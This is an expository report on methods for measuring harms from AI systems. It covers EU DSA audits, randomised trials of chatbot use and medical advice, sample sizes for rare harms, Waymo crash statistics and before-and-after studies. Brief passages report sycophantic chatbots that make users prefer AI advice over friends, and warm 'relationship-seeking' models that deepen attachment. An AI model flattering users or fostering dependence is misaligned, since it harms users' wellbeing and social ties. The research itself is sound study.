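The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. They cover much more than bias, including how companies assess and reduce risks to children, public health and fundamental rights. Compliance with the basic duty is much better than in New York, and 19 providers published reports in the first round at the end of 2024, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025).

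But the auditors mostly checked paperwork. Albert (2025) reviewed the conclusions on risk management in all 19 reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* The auditors checked whether a company had a documented process for assessing risks and had matched each risk with a response, but seldom judged whether the response worked. Solarova and colleagues found similar problems in the audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors relied on financial-auditing techniques such as reading documents and interviewing managers, which can't show what an algorithm recommends to a 14-year-old. Solarova and colleagues recommend adding simulated-user tests. Zornetta (2026), who also examined reports on 19 services, found that auditors had trouble verifying even what platforms disclosed about themselves.

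The companies choose their auditors, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. Only X, formerly Twitter, received negative opinions on risk management in the first round. It refused to follow the recommendations of its auditor, FTI Consulting, and hired another firm, BDO, for the second round. BDO gave no opinion on any duty that the European Commission was already investigating. Auditors had done the same for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first round, saying the Commission might have evidence they hadn't seen. As Albert points out, this practice removes independent scrutiny where there is most reason to suspect a problem.

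Auditors sometimes find their own clients non-compliant. The accounting firm KPMG, one of the auditors, reports that content moderation drew the most negative opinions in the second round, which covered 23 services. In the 2026 round, FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, after the site again refused to verify the age of all its users. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, caution that the reports don't establish whether companies are keeping users safe.

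These audits will soon matter for chatbots too. The Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). If OpenAI's auditors follow the usual methods, they could confirm that the company has a written process for conversations about suicide without posing as a user in crisis to see how ChatGPT replies.

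## Randomised experiments

An audit can establish that a chatbot gives bad advice, but not what happens to the people who receive it. Researchers can find out by choosing at random who uses the chatbot. Suppose they recruit 10,000 people and toss a coin for each one, so that about 5,000 get a chatbot and 5,000 don't. A month later, 400 people in the chatbot group have become depressed, compared with 300 in the other group. The coin tosses will have divided lonely people, heavy drinkers and people about to lose their jobs almost evenly between the groups, along with people who differ in ways nobody thought to measure. Apart from chance variation, about 300 people in the chatbot group would therefore have become depressed anyway, so the chatbot caused a net increase of about 100 cases.

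The experiment shows what would have happened to the group without the chatbot, but not what would have happened to any one person in it. Nobody can tell which of the 400 would have stayed well. Because the chatbot may also have protected some people, the probability that it caused any one case could be anywhere from 25 to 100 per cent.

### Being offered a chatbot and using it

Some people given a chatbot never open it. Suppose only half of the 5,000 opened theirs. Comparing everyone in the two groups as the coin assigned them still gives a fair estimate of the effect of *offering* the chatbot, which is 2 extra cases per 100 people. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat analysis. If the offer had no effect on people who ignored it, all the extra cases came from the 2,500 users, so the effect of *using* the chatbot was 4 extra cases per 100 users. Comparing those users directly with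 everyone else would be a mistake, because they chose to open the chatbot and may have been lonelier to begin with.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants, 306 of them for two weeks and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked the most common services. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, roughly enough to move an average person from the 50th to the 46th percentile of loneliness. They also met more people in person, but their mood and wider well-being did not measurably change.

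Among those in the two-week group who finished the study, 81 per cent stayed off AI throughout. Dividing 0.10 by 0.81 gives an effect of about 0.12 for people who complied, assuming those who lapsed got no benefit. Someone who lapsed once probably got most of the benefit, so the true figure is likely between 0.10 and 0.12.

Uneven dropout is a bigger worry. About 26 per cent of the one-day group left before the final survey, against 14 per cent of the two-week group, who could earn a much larger bonus. By a rough calculation, the result would disappear if the additional people who left the one-day group had become less lonely than those who stayed by about 0.7 standard deviations, which is a large difference but a possible one. Participants also knew how long they had to abstain, and some may have reported feeling less lonely because they expected to.

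Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so any loneliness it caused probably didn't come from treating it as a companion. Some said that during the two weeks they asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI.

### Heavy use in the OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice). They measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and "problematic use",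 meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences.

Participants ended the month slightly less lonely on average, but also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the time of year, had caused these changes. The differences between conditions were small. People who used either voice were less lonely than those who used text, by at most 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4, and less dependent, by at most 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 5. People who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier and slightly less dependent than those who could choose any topic.

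People who spent longer with the chatbot each day were lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher for dependence and problematic use. But participants chose how long to chat, and their daily averages ranged from 1 minute to nearly 28. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which removes only some of the confounding. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and chatted more as a result. To test whether heavy use causes loneliness, researchers would have to assign some people five minutes a day and others, say, an hour.

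The comparison between voice and text has a similar problem, because the researchers adjusted it for time spent. The expressive voice led people to chat for longer, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore unusually keen for the text group, while someone who talked for that long was typical of the voice group. Comparing the two loses part of the protection that random assignment provides.

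### Varying the chatbot's behaviour

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomised the suspected cause of harm, a model's "relationship-seeking" behaviour. They altered the internal activity of an open-weight model, Llama 3.1, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. The warmest versions expressed emotions, confided in users and signalled that they cared about the relationship. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one randomly assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

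Compared with the colder versions, the warmer ones left people about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended. They also increased people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by about 6 points. Attachment peaked with a moderately warm version rather than rising steadily with warmth. Emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being, differed between the two groups by no more than about 0.05 standard deviations.

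The researchers also looked for people who liked the chatbot less over time but became sadder to part from it, which they regard as a possible sign of dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people who get a warmer version instead of a colder one, one more will show this pattern, which is about 4 in every 100. The 23 is a "number needed to harm", a standard measure in medicine, but medical researchers usually use it for illnesses or injuries. Nobody has shown that people with this pattern later come to harm.

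Trials of whether chatbots relieve loneliness seem to disagree, partly because they use different comparison conditions. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) found relief over a week. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a longer trial with first-semester students. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) tested Replika, a popular companion app, and *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises the results. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) followed university students who had access to a mental health AI.

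| Trial | Comparator | Length | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBC Psychology, 296 students | Texting a random fellow student, or writing one sentence a day in a journal | 2 weeks | Fell only among those who texted a person |
| Replika, 183 people | Word games | 3 weeks | No overall effect |
| *AI for Proactive Mental Health* | Students in a control group | One semester | Fell in both groups, faster with the AI |

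In the semester-long trial, loneliness fell even in the control group, probably because students were making friends. Without that group, the researchers might have credited the AI with the whole improvement. The choice of comparator also matters. In the student texting trial, the chatbot did no worse than a journal but did worse than a stranger. A chatbot that replaces human company could therefore leave a person lonelier than that company would have, even if it does no harm compared with doing nothing.

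Flattery may make that replacement more likely. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports that after three weeks with a flattering AI, people were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions.

### Medical advice: the model, the person and both together

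When someone makes a bad decision after consulting a chatbot, the fault may lie in the model's knowledge or in the exchange between model and user. Researchers can tell which by giving the same task to the model alone, to people without the model, and to people using it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with 1,298 British adults.

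Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as one in which a student develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose one of five levels of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. The researchers also gave each full scenario directly to the models.

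| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | Somewhat under half | No significant difference from people using a model |

Given the whole case, the models named a relevant condition nearly every time, so people's failure to do so with a model's help came mainly from how people and models worked together. The models chose the wrong level of care 44 per cent of the time, so much of the failure on that task lies in the models themselves. Finding out whether access to a model harmed anyone requires comparing the two groups of people. Those with a model were worse at naming conditions than those with their usual sources, but about equally good at deciding what to do. Comparison with a control group that had no outside help would have measured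 a different effect, because some of what a chatbot offers is also available from a search engine.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, compared with 95 per cent when they were given the full scenario. Participants then left out many of the correct suggestions, and fewer than 35 per cent of their final answers named a relevant condition. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. Two participants described almost the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. The model correctly told that person to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

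Patients leave things out when they talk to doctors as well as to chatbots, and doctors deal with this by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis in 66 of 80 cases. Chatbots often do not ask. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on conversations about symptoms, with brief instructions on the task. When the models should have asked for more information, they did so only 33.5 per cent of the time.

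A Google trial suggests that better design can fix part of the problem. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to five versions of a symptom-checking chatbot that differed in their instructions. One version let the user lead the conversation, while the other four drew out more information. Among users who later reported a doctor's diagnosis, those four versions' diagnoses were about 28 per cent more accurate on average. Some of the apparent user error in the British trial was therefore probably a fault in the system's design. However, the Google trial did not measure whether people made better decisions.

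Tests with simulated users would have missed much of this. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 per cent of the time. Their results in each scenario were also unrelated to how well real people named conditions.

### What a model adds to the internet

The same logic applies to dangerous knowledge. A model that can answer expert questions about biology adds little risk if novices can't use its answers in the laboratory, or if they could do just as well with a search engine.

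*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks over eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models. The assessors did not know who had used a model. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent).

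This result is much less reassuring than it looks, because nine successes in total are too few for a precise comparison. The researchers had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group to succeed. The data are compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by three quarters to models raising it 2.6-fold. The experiment also tested models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help novices more.

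### How many people a rare harm requires

The problem is far worse for rare harms. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 people would have a psychotic episode during a study without a chatbot, and that a chatbot doubles this to 2 in 10,000. If p₁ and p₂ are the two risks, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 comes from the conventional choice of an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect (the study's "power") and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if there is none. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.0003 / 0.0001², or about 235,000 people per group. There would be only about 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other. Detecting smaller effects takes even more people, while detecting more common harms takes far fewer.

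| Risk without the chatbot, per 10,000 | Risk with it, per 10,000 | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 785,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 235,000 |
| 10 | 20 | 23,500 |
| 100 | 200 | 2,300 |

Zhao and colleagues paid each participant $22.25 for completing their surveys. Paying 470,000 people at that rate would cost more than $10 million. A trial the size of the OpenAI and MIT one, with 981 people, would have about an 82 per cent chance of recording no cases, even if everyone in it faced the doubled risk. Finding no cases would still be consistent with a true risk as high as about 30 in 10,000.

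A large AI company could easily find enough people, since 470,000 is less than 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users. Measuring the outcome would be harder. If the company used a classifier that caught 90 per cent of the cases in its chat logs but wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of other users, it would need about 10 million people per group. Even then, the comparison would be valid only if false alarms were equally common in both groups, which might not be true if one version of the chatbot made people write more dramatically.

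### Substitute outcomes and ethical limits

Researchers usually avoid the need for very large samples by measuring a *substitute outcome*, something more common that they expect to precede the harm, such as loneliness scores or sadness at ending a conversation. But a substitute can change without any change in the harm. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmer chatbots increased attachment but had no detectable effect on emotional health.

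Average health scores have the opposite weakness, because they can barely change even when a few people are badly harmed. If a chatbot made 1 person in 1,000 worse by three standard deviations, the group's average would change by only 0.003 standard deviations, far too little for any of these trials to detect. The four weeks of results from British adults are therefore good evidence against a large average effect but provide almost no information about rare crises.

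Recruiting people at high risk would reduce the sample needed, but researchers have most reason to protect these people. No ethics committee should approve a trial that gives people prone to psychosis a chatbot designed to agree with their delusions. Bean and colleagues avoided danger by using invented illnesses, but this removed the fear and urgency that real patients feel. Researchers can also take exposure away, as Zhao and colleagues did. A company could also give a new safeguard to a random half of its users before releasing it to everyone, which would leave nobody less protected than before. If crises were then rarer in that half than in the other, that would be evidence that the old version had been causing some of them.

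### Short trials and changing models

Participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial used ChatGPT for an average of about two and a half hours over the whole month, whereas Allan Brooks used it for 300 hours in three weeks. A trial of light use can't rule out harm that appears only after very long conversations. None of these studies would detect a harm that takes a year to develop.

Longer studies have more trouble keeping participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and tried to survey them again about a year later, but only 37 per cent responded. The researchers adjusted statistically for the missing people, but no adjustment can guarantee that those who dropped out were doing as well as similar people who replied. The study also did not assign anyone to use the app, so confounding remains a problem.

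An AI product may change before a long trial ends or its results are published. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and their article appeared about 16 months later, when newer models had replaced the ones they tested. In the biology trial, companies released two new models during the eight weeks, and the researchers gave participants access to them. This kept the test closer to what a novice could use, but the result applies to a changing mixture of models. Kirk and colleagues could keep their model fixed because they ran an open-weight one themselves, but it was far smaller than the leading commercial models.

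## Comparing outcomes with and without a system

Most AI systems reach the public without random assignment, so researchers have to compare places, periods or people that have a system with others that don't. The comparison is fair only if both groups would have had similar outcomes without the system. Driverless cars are the best-measured case because companies must report the cars' crashes, police have recorded human drivers' crashes for decades, and one large operator publishes the distance its cars travel.

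### The American crash-reporting order

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, has required named carmakers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving, or driver-assistance systems that both steer and control speed. A crash counts if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

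NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives companies five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. If the car was driving itself, companies must also report a crash within five days if a vehicle is towed away, and they must report lesser crashes monthly, generally when the damage exceeds $1,000. The duty begins when the company hears of a crash from any source, including a lawsuit, even if it hasn't checked the facts. Unlike a medical device maker, the company doesn't first have to judge whether its product may have contributed.

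The order does not require companies to report mileage. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes serious enough that a person would probably have reported them to the police. The driverless cars of Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operations in October 2023, had 41 such crashes. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but Cruise did not, so outsiders cannot tell from these counts which fleet crashed more often per mile.

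### Matching robotaxis with human drivers

Researchers also need a human crash rate for similar driving. They match on place, because some city streets are more dangerous than others, and on road type, because Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways in those years. Matching on severity is hardest, because until June 2025 companies had to report any contact that caused damage, however slight, while human drivers often don't report much more serious crashes. Around half of all human crashes and a third of those with injuries are never reported to the police, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body.

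*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) assessed severity by reading the reports. The researchers reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, then removed those that happened off public roads, involved manual driving or were not crashes. Two more had no usable description, which left 736. For each one, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors and a well-known brand. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases.

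They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, together 22 per cent of the sample. Waymo cars with no human driver were involved in 64 of these 159 crashes over about 50 million miles. Their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years. Allowing for the margin of error, the reduction is between 60 and 75 per cent.

This result depends heavily on the judgement about severity, as the numbers in the study make clear.

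| Driverless Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the sample | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The comparison in the first row is unfair to Waymo because it counts every Waymo crash, even minor scrapes, but only the human crashes that someone reported. Still, a critic could use the same federal file to argue that robotaxis are nearly twice as dangerous as human drivers.

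Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements against mentions of the police in the reports. Police were mentioned in 16 per cent of the crashes they had coded "no", 42 per cent of the "maybes" and 68 per cent of the "yeses". They conclude that their method, if anything, made the robotaxis look worse than they were. The totals slightly suggest the opposite, because those percentages imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 they counted. Police can attend a crash without filing a report, so this doesn't show that 159 is too low. Even if it is too low, raising Waymo's count by the same proportion would leave its rate 64 per cent below the human one.

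The gap varied a good deal between cities.

| City | Waymo's driverless miles | Crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

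Austin's figure is nearly worthless because it is based on only two crashes. The true rate could be anywhere from 87 per cent below the human rate to almost four times as high. In San Francisco, the human figure probably understates how often people crash on the streets Waymo used, because it covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and quieter surroundings, while Waymo drove mostly within the city itself. The human figure for Phoenix may be too high because it includes more minor crashes. Arizona's threshold for reporting damage is $300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas.

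The study found an injury rate 81 per cent below that of human drivers. Part of this gap exists because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside to be hurt. Having nobody inside does prevent injuries if an empty robotaxi replaces a car with a driver in it, but it is not evidence of better driving.

### Waymo's own estimates

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), Waymo's own study, covered 56.7 million driverless miles to January 2025. It compared Waymo's cars with human-driven vehicles of the same type, on the same types of road and in the same places. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes involving any injury, a suspected serious injury or an airbag deployment. Collisions between vehicles at junctions accounted for the largest share of the reduction, and crashes of this type with injuries were 96 per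 cent rarer. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo's cars.

Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. It reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The second figure compares about 3 crashes with the about 58 expected at the human rate.

Waymo's figure of 82 per cent is higher than the IIHS figure of 68 per cent mainly because Waymo's covers injuries, while the IIHS figure includes crashes that only damaged property. For injuries alone, the two estimates nearly agree, although they are calculated from very different rates.

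| Crashes with injuries, per million miles | IIHS, to December 2024 | Waymo, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's driverless cars | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Human drivers | 1.49 | 3.77 |
| Difference | 81% lower | 82% lower |

Waymo counts every crash in which anyone reports an injury, while Teoh and colleagues dropped crashes they thought a person wouldn't have reported. Waymo then raises the human rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that police never hear about. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous.

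Without the allowance for unreported crashes, Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 to about 74 per cent. The weighting by location matters even more in San Francisco, where Waymo puts the human injury rate at 6.71 per million miles and IIHS puts it at 1.27. The allowance accounts for a factor of only about 1.5 in this 5.3-fold difference. Most of the rest probably comes from comparing Waymo with drivers on busy city streets instead of drivers across the whole urban area. Waymo's approach seems closer to the right question, but it relies on a model that a sceptic has to check. Waymo's injury rate is still 47 per cent lower under about the harshest comparison the data allow, which pairs Waymo's higher count for its San Francisco cars with the lower human rate from IIHS.

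Comparisons can also go wrong when the two rates count different things. American police recorded about 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look nearly 80 per cent worse if compared with the crash rate.

Both sets of estimates compare robotaxis with human drivers on average, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. This is a fair way to estimate what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary driving, but it doesn't show that a robotaxi is safer than a sober, attentive driver. Nobody has good data on how many miles such drivers cover. Newer cars are easier to identify than attentive drivers. In a study of insurance claims that Waymo cites, its cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than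 all human-driven vehicles and 90 per cent fewer than recent models, so newer safety equipment explains little of the gap.

Neither comparison is fully independent of Waymo, since IIHS had to use the company's mileage data. The results may not carry over to other fleets, new cities or later software. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) treats each software release as a change in the risk that an insurer covers. In its model of 648 Waymo crashes, a city's own record received only 12 to 46 per cent of the weight in the estimate of its crash rate, and data from the other cities received the rest.

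Crash rates also leave out harms that don't involve a crash. TTNews reports that Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses and drove through construction zones at speed, and that self-driving vehicles have got in the way of emergency crews. If a patient died because a self-driving vehicle delayed an ambulance, the death would not appear in crash reports.

### Why deaths need far more miles

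There were no fatal crashes involving driverless cars in the IIHS data, but 50 million miles is too few for this to mean much. If a fleet's true rate of fatal crashes is r per mile, the chance of seeing none in N miles is about e^(−rN). That chance falls to 5 per cent when rN is 3. A fleet with no fatal crashes in N miles can therefore rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above

3 / N

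With no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, the upper limit on a robotaxi fleet's rate is 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million. A fleet with more than twice the human rate could therefore also have had no fatal crashes over that distance. The fleet would have needed about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate was below the human one.

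Even a safe fleet will eventually be involved in a fatal crash, if only because someone else drives into one of its cars. Researchers then have to compare two rates. This takes more miles, especially when the event is rare or the difference is small, as Schwall, Daniel and colleagues point out in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). The table applies a standard approximation to the human rates from the IIHS study to estimate the miles needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference.

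| True rate compared with human drivers | Crashes reported to police | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% lower | 45 million miles | 8.3 billion miles |
| 50% lower | 6.4 million miles | 1.2 billion miles |
| 80% lower | 2.1 million miles | 390 million miles |

Waymo does not report deaths separately because, it says, it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. At the human rate above, a fleet would have about six fatal crashes on average in 271 million miles, so only a count of zero or one would be clearly lower.

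In the meantime, serious injuries are the best available guide to deaths. They support the view that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, but they don't prove it, because a system could avoid ordinary serious crashes and still have a rare fault that is usually fatal.

### What crash reports can and cannot compare

NHTSA created its reporting order to find defects. A presentation by one of its staff, Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, describes the data as descriptive and makes no claims about safety. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that people often ignore this distinction, and they identify five ways in which a comparison based on such data can fail:

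- the recorded event isn't a good measure of safety
- the number of opportunities for it is unknown or differs
- the systems operate in different conditions
- companies detect, define or describe events differently
- the company that controls the evidence has an interest in the result

California's old "disengagement" reports had most of these problems. Companies had to report how often automation was switched off during road tests, and observers used the figures to rank the companies. A company could improve its figure by testing on easy streets. It could also tell its test drivers to intervene less, which might make the tests more dangerous.

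Lin and colleagues want evaluators to write an "evaluation contract" before using such data, setting out the claim, the outcome, the measure of exposure, the conditions, the comparator and who has access to the evidence. They don't test whether contracts improve evaluations, and most of their objections apply more to raw counts than to careful studies. Teoh and colleagues defined their outcome, measured exposure by mileage and matched the roads, so their comparison avoids the worst of these errors. The conflict of interest is harder to remove, because Waymo writes the crash descriptions that outsiders categorize and supplies the mileage they use to calculate crash rates.

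Basic facts in the reports can be wrong too. NHTSA acknowledges that companies sometimes reported driver assistance as automated driving, and the reverse.

When mileage data are missing, researchers can compare the *types* of crash instead. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort crash descriptions from every company that reports automated-driving crashes, then compared driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of crashes involving human drivers. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. The share involving only one vehicle was also smaller, at 19 to 56 per cent of the human share. Both findings held under every definition of a reportable crash that Jang tried.

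In rear-end crashes above a minimum severity, the automated car hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit it from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. The difference could mean that automated cars are good at stopping in time, or that they brake abruptly and get hit more often. But Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were, if anything, rear-ended less often per mile than human-driven cars.

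A type of crash can make up a larger share of a system's crashes than of human drivers' crashes even if the system has fewer of them per mile. Waymo's latest figures include 88 injury crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another. These made up about 48 per cent of its total, compared with 17 per cent for human drivers, but Waymo had 48 per cent fewer of them per mile than human drivers did.

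Jang also found that towing is a poor sign of a severe crash in the federal data, because companies often collect a car that can't resume driving itself even if the damage is slight. Only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. When Jang counted any tow as severe, severe reversing crashes seemed ten times as common among driverless cars as among human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no severe reversing crashes remained.

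The language model was also a weak point, matching the structured data on crash type only 74 per cent of the time. In 26 crashes, the damage showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified only 7 of them, probably because it followed the company's wording. Jang therefore used the structured data for the rear-end comparison. The finding about turns is less certain because the structured data don't show which crashes were of this type.

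### Colonoscopies before and after AI

Few other AI systems have anything like the crash data. Researchers often have only a record of outcomes before and after an organisation introduced a system, and something else may have changed at the same time.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used such records to study whether doctors who get used to AI become worse at working without it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that highlights suspicious areas on the screen. Afterwards, doctors did some examinations with the software and some without, depending on the date.

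The study compared unassisted examinations in the three months before the software arrived with those in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) after. The confidence interval for this drop of 6 percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

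If the software caused the drop, about 39 of the 648 patients had an adenoma that the doctors missed but would have found a few months earlier. An audit of the software would also not detect this harm, because the software was switched off when it happened.

But the study had no comparison group that never used AI, and the clinics' workload changed. They carried out 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those that used AI. Busier doctors may look less carefully. The patients in the two periods could also have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture, such as their symptoms or reasons for the examination.

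The examinations done with AI give a further reason for doubt, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of them, which is also lower than the 28.4 per cent before the software arrived. Perhaps the doctors' skills had declined so much that the software only partly made up for it. A heavier workload or lower-risk patients would be a simpler explanation, since either would reduce detection both with and without AI. The difference between 25.3 and 28.4 per cent is small enough to be chance, so it isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

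Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have paid less attention on days without the software, which would be easier to reverse. A follow-up could test this by recording where doctors look on the screen, or by withdrawing the software for several months to see whether detection recovers. It would benefit most from including similar clinics that had not yet introduced AI, for comparison.

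### Difference-in-differences

With such clinics, researchers could use a method called *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group that got the system:

effect = (after − before, with the system) − (after − before, without it)

Suppose detection fell from 28 to 22 per cent in clinics that introduced AI, and from 27 to 23 per cent over the same months in clinics that did not. Detection fell by 6 percentage points in the first group and 4 in the second, so the estimated effect of AI is a fall of 2 points. The other 4 points came from something that affected both groups, such as a busy winter.

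The comparison assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the system, even if they started at different levels. This assumption is known as *parallel trends*. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the system, but they can check whether the groups changed similarly in earlier years. Similar changes make the assumption more believable but don't rule out a new influence that affected only one group.

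Staggered introduction helps separate the effects of an AI system from those of other events. If clinics adopt AI in different months and detection drops at each one soon after it starts, a single national event is a poor explanation. Clinics that haven't started yet serve as the comparison group.

The analysis can go wrong if it uses earlier adopters as the comparison for later ones. Suppose AI lowers detection by 2 points in each year of use, and clinic A starts in the first year and clinic B in the second. During the second year both fall by 2 points, so comparing B with A gives an effect of zero, although the software is harming patients at both. Researchers can avoid this by using only clinics that haven't adopted yet as the comparison.

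### Has AI reduced young people's employment?

The same methods are central to a dispute about whether AI has reduced employment among young Americans. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly records from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of workers. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then followed employment by age group until July 2025. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development, fell by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall.

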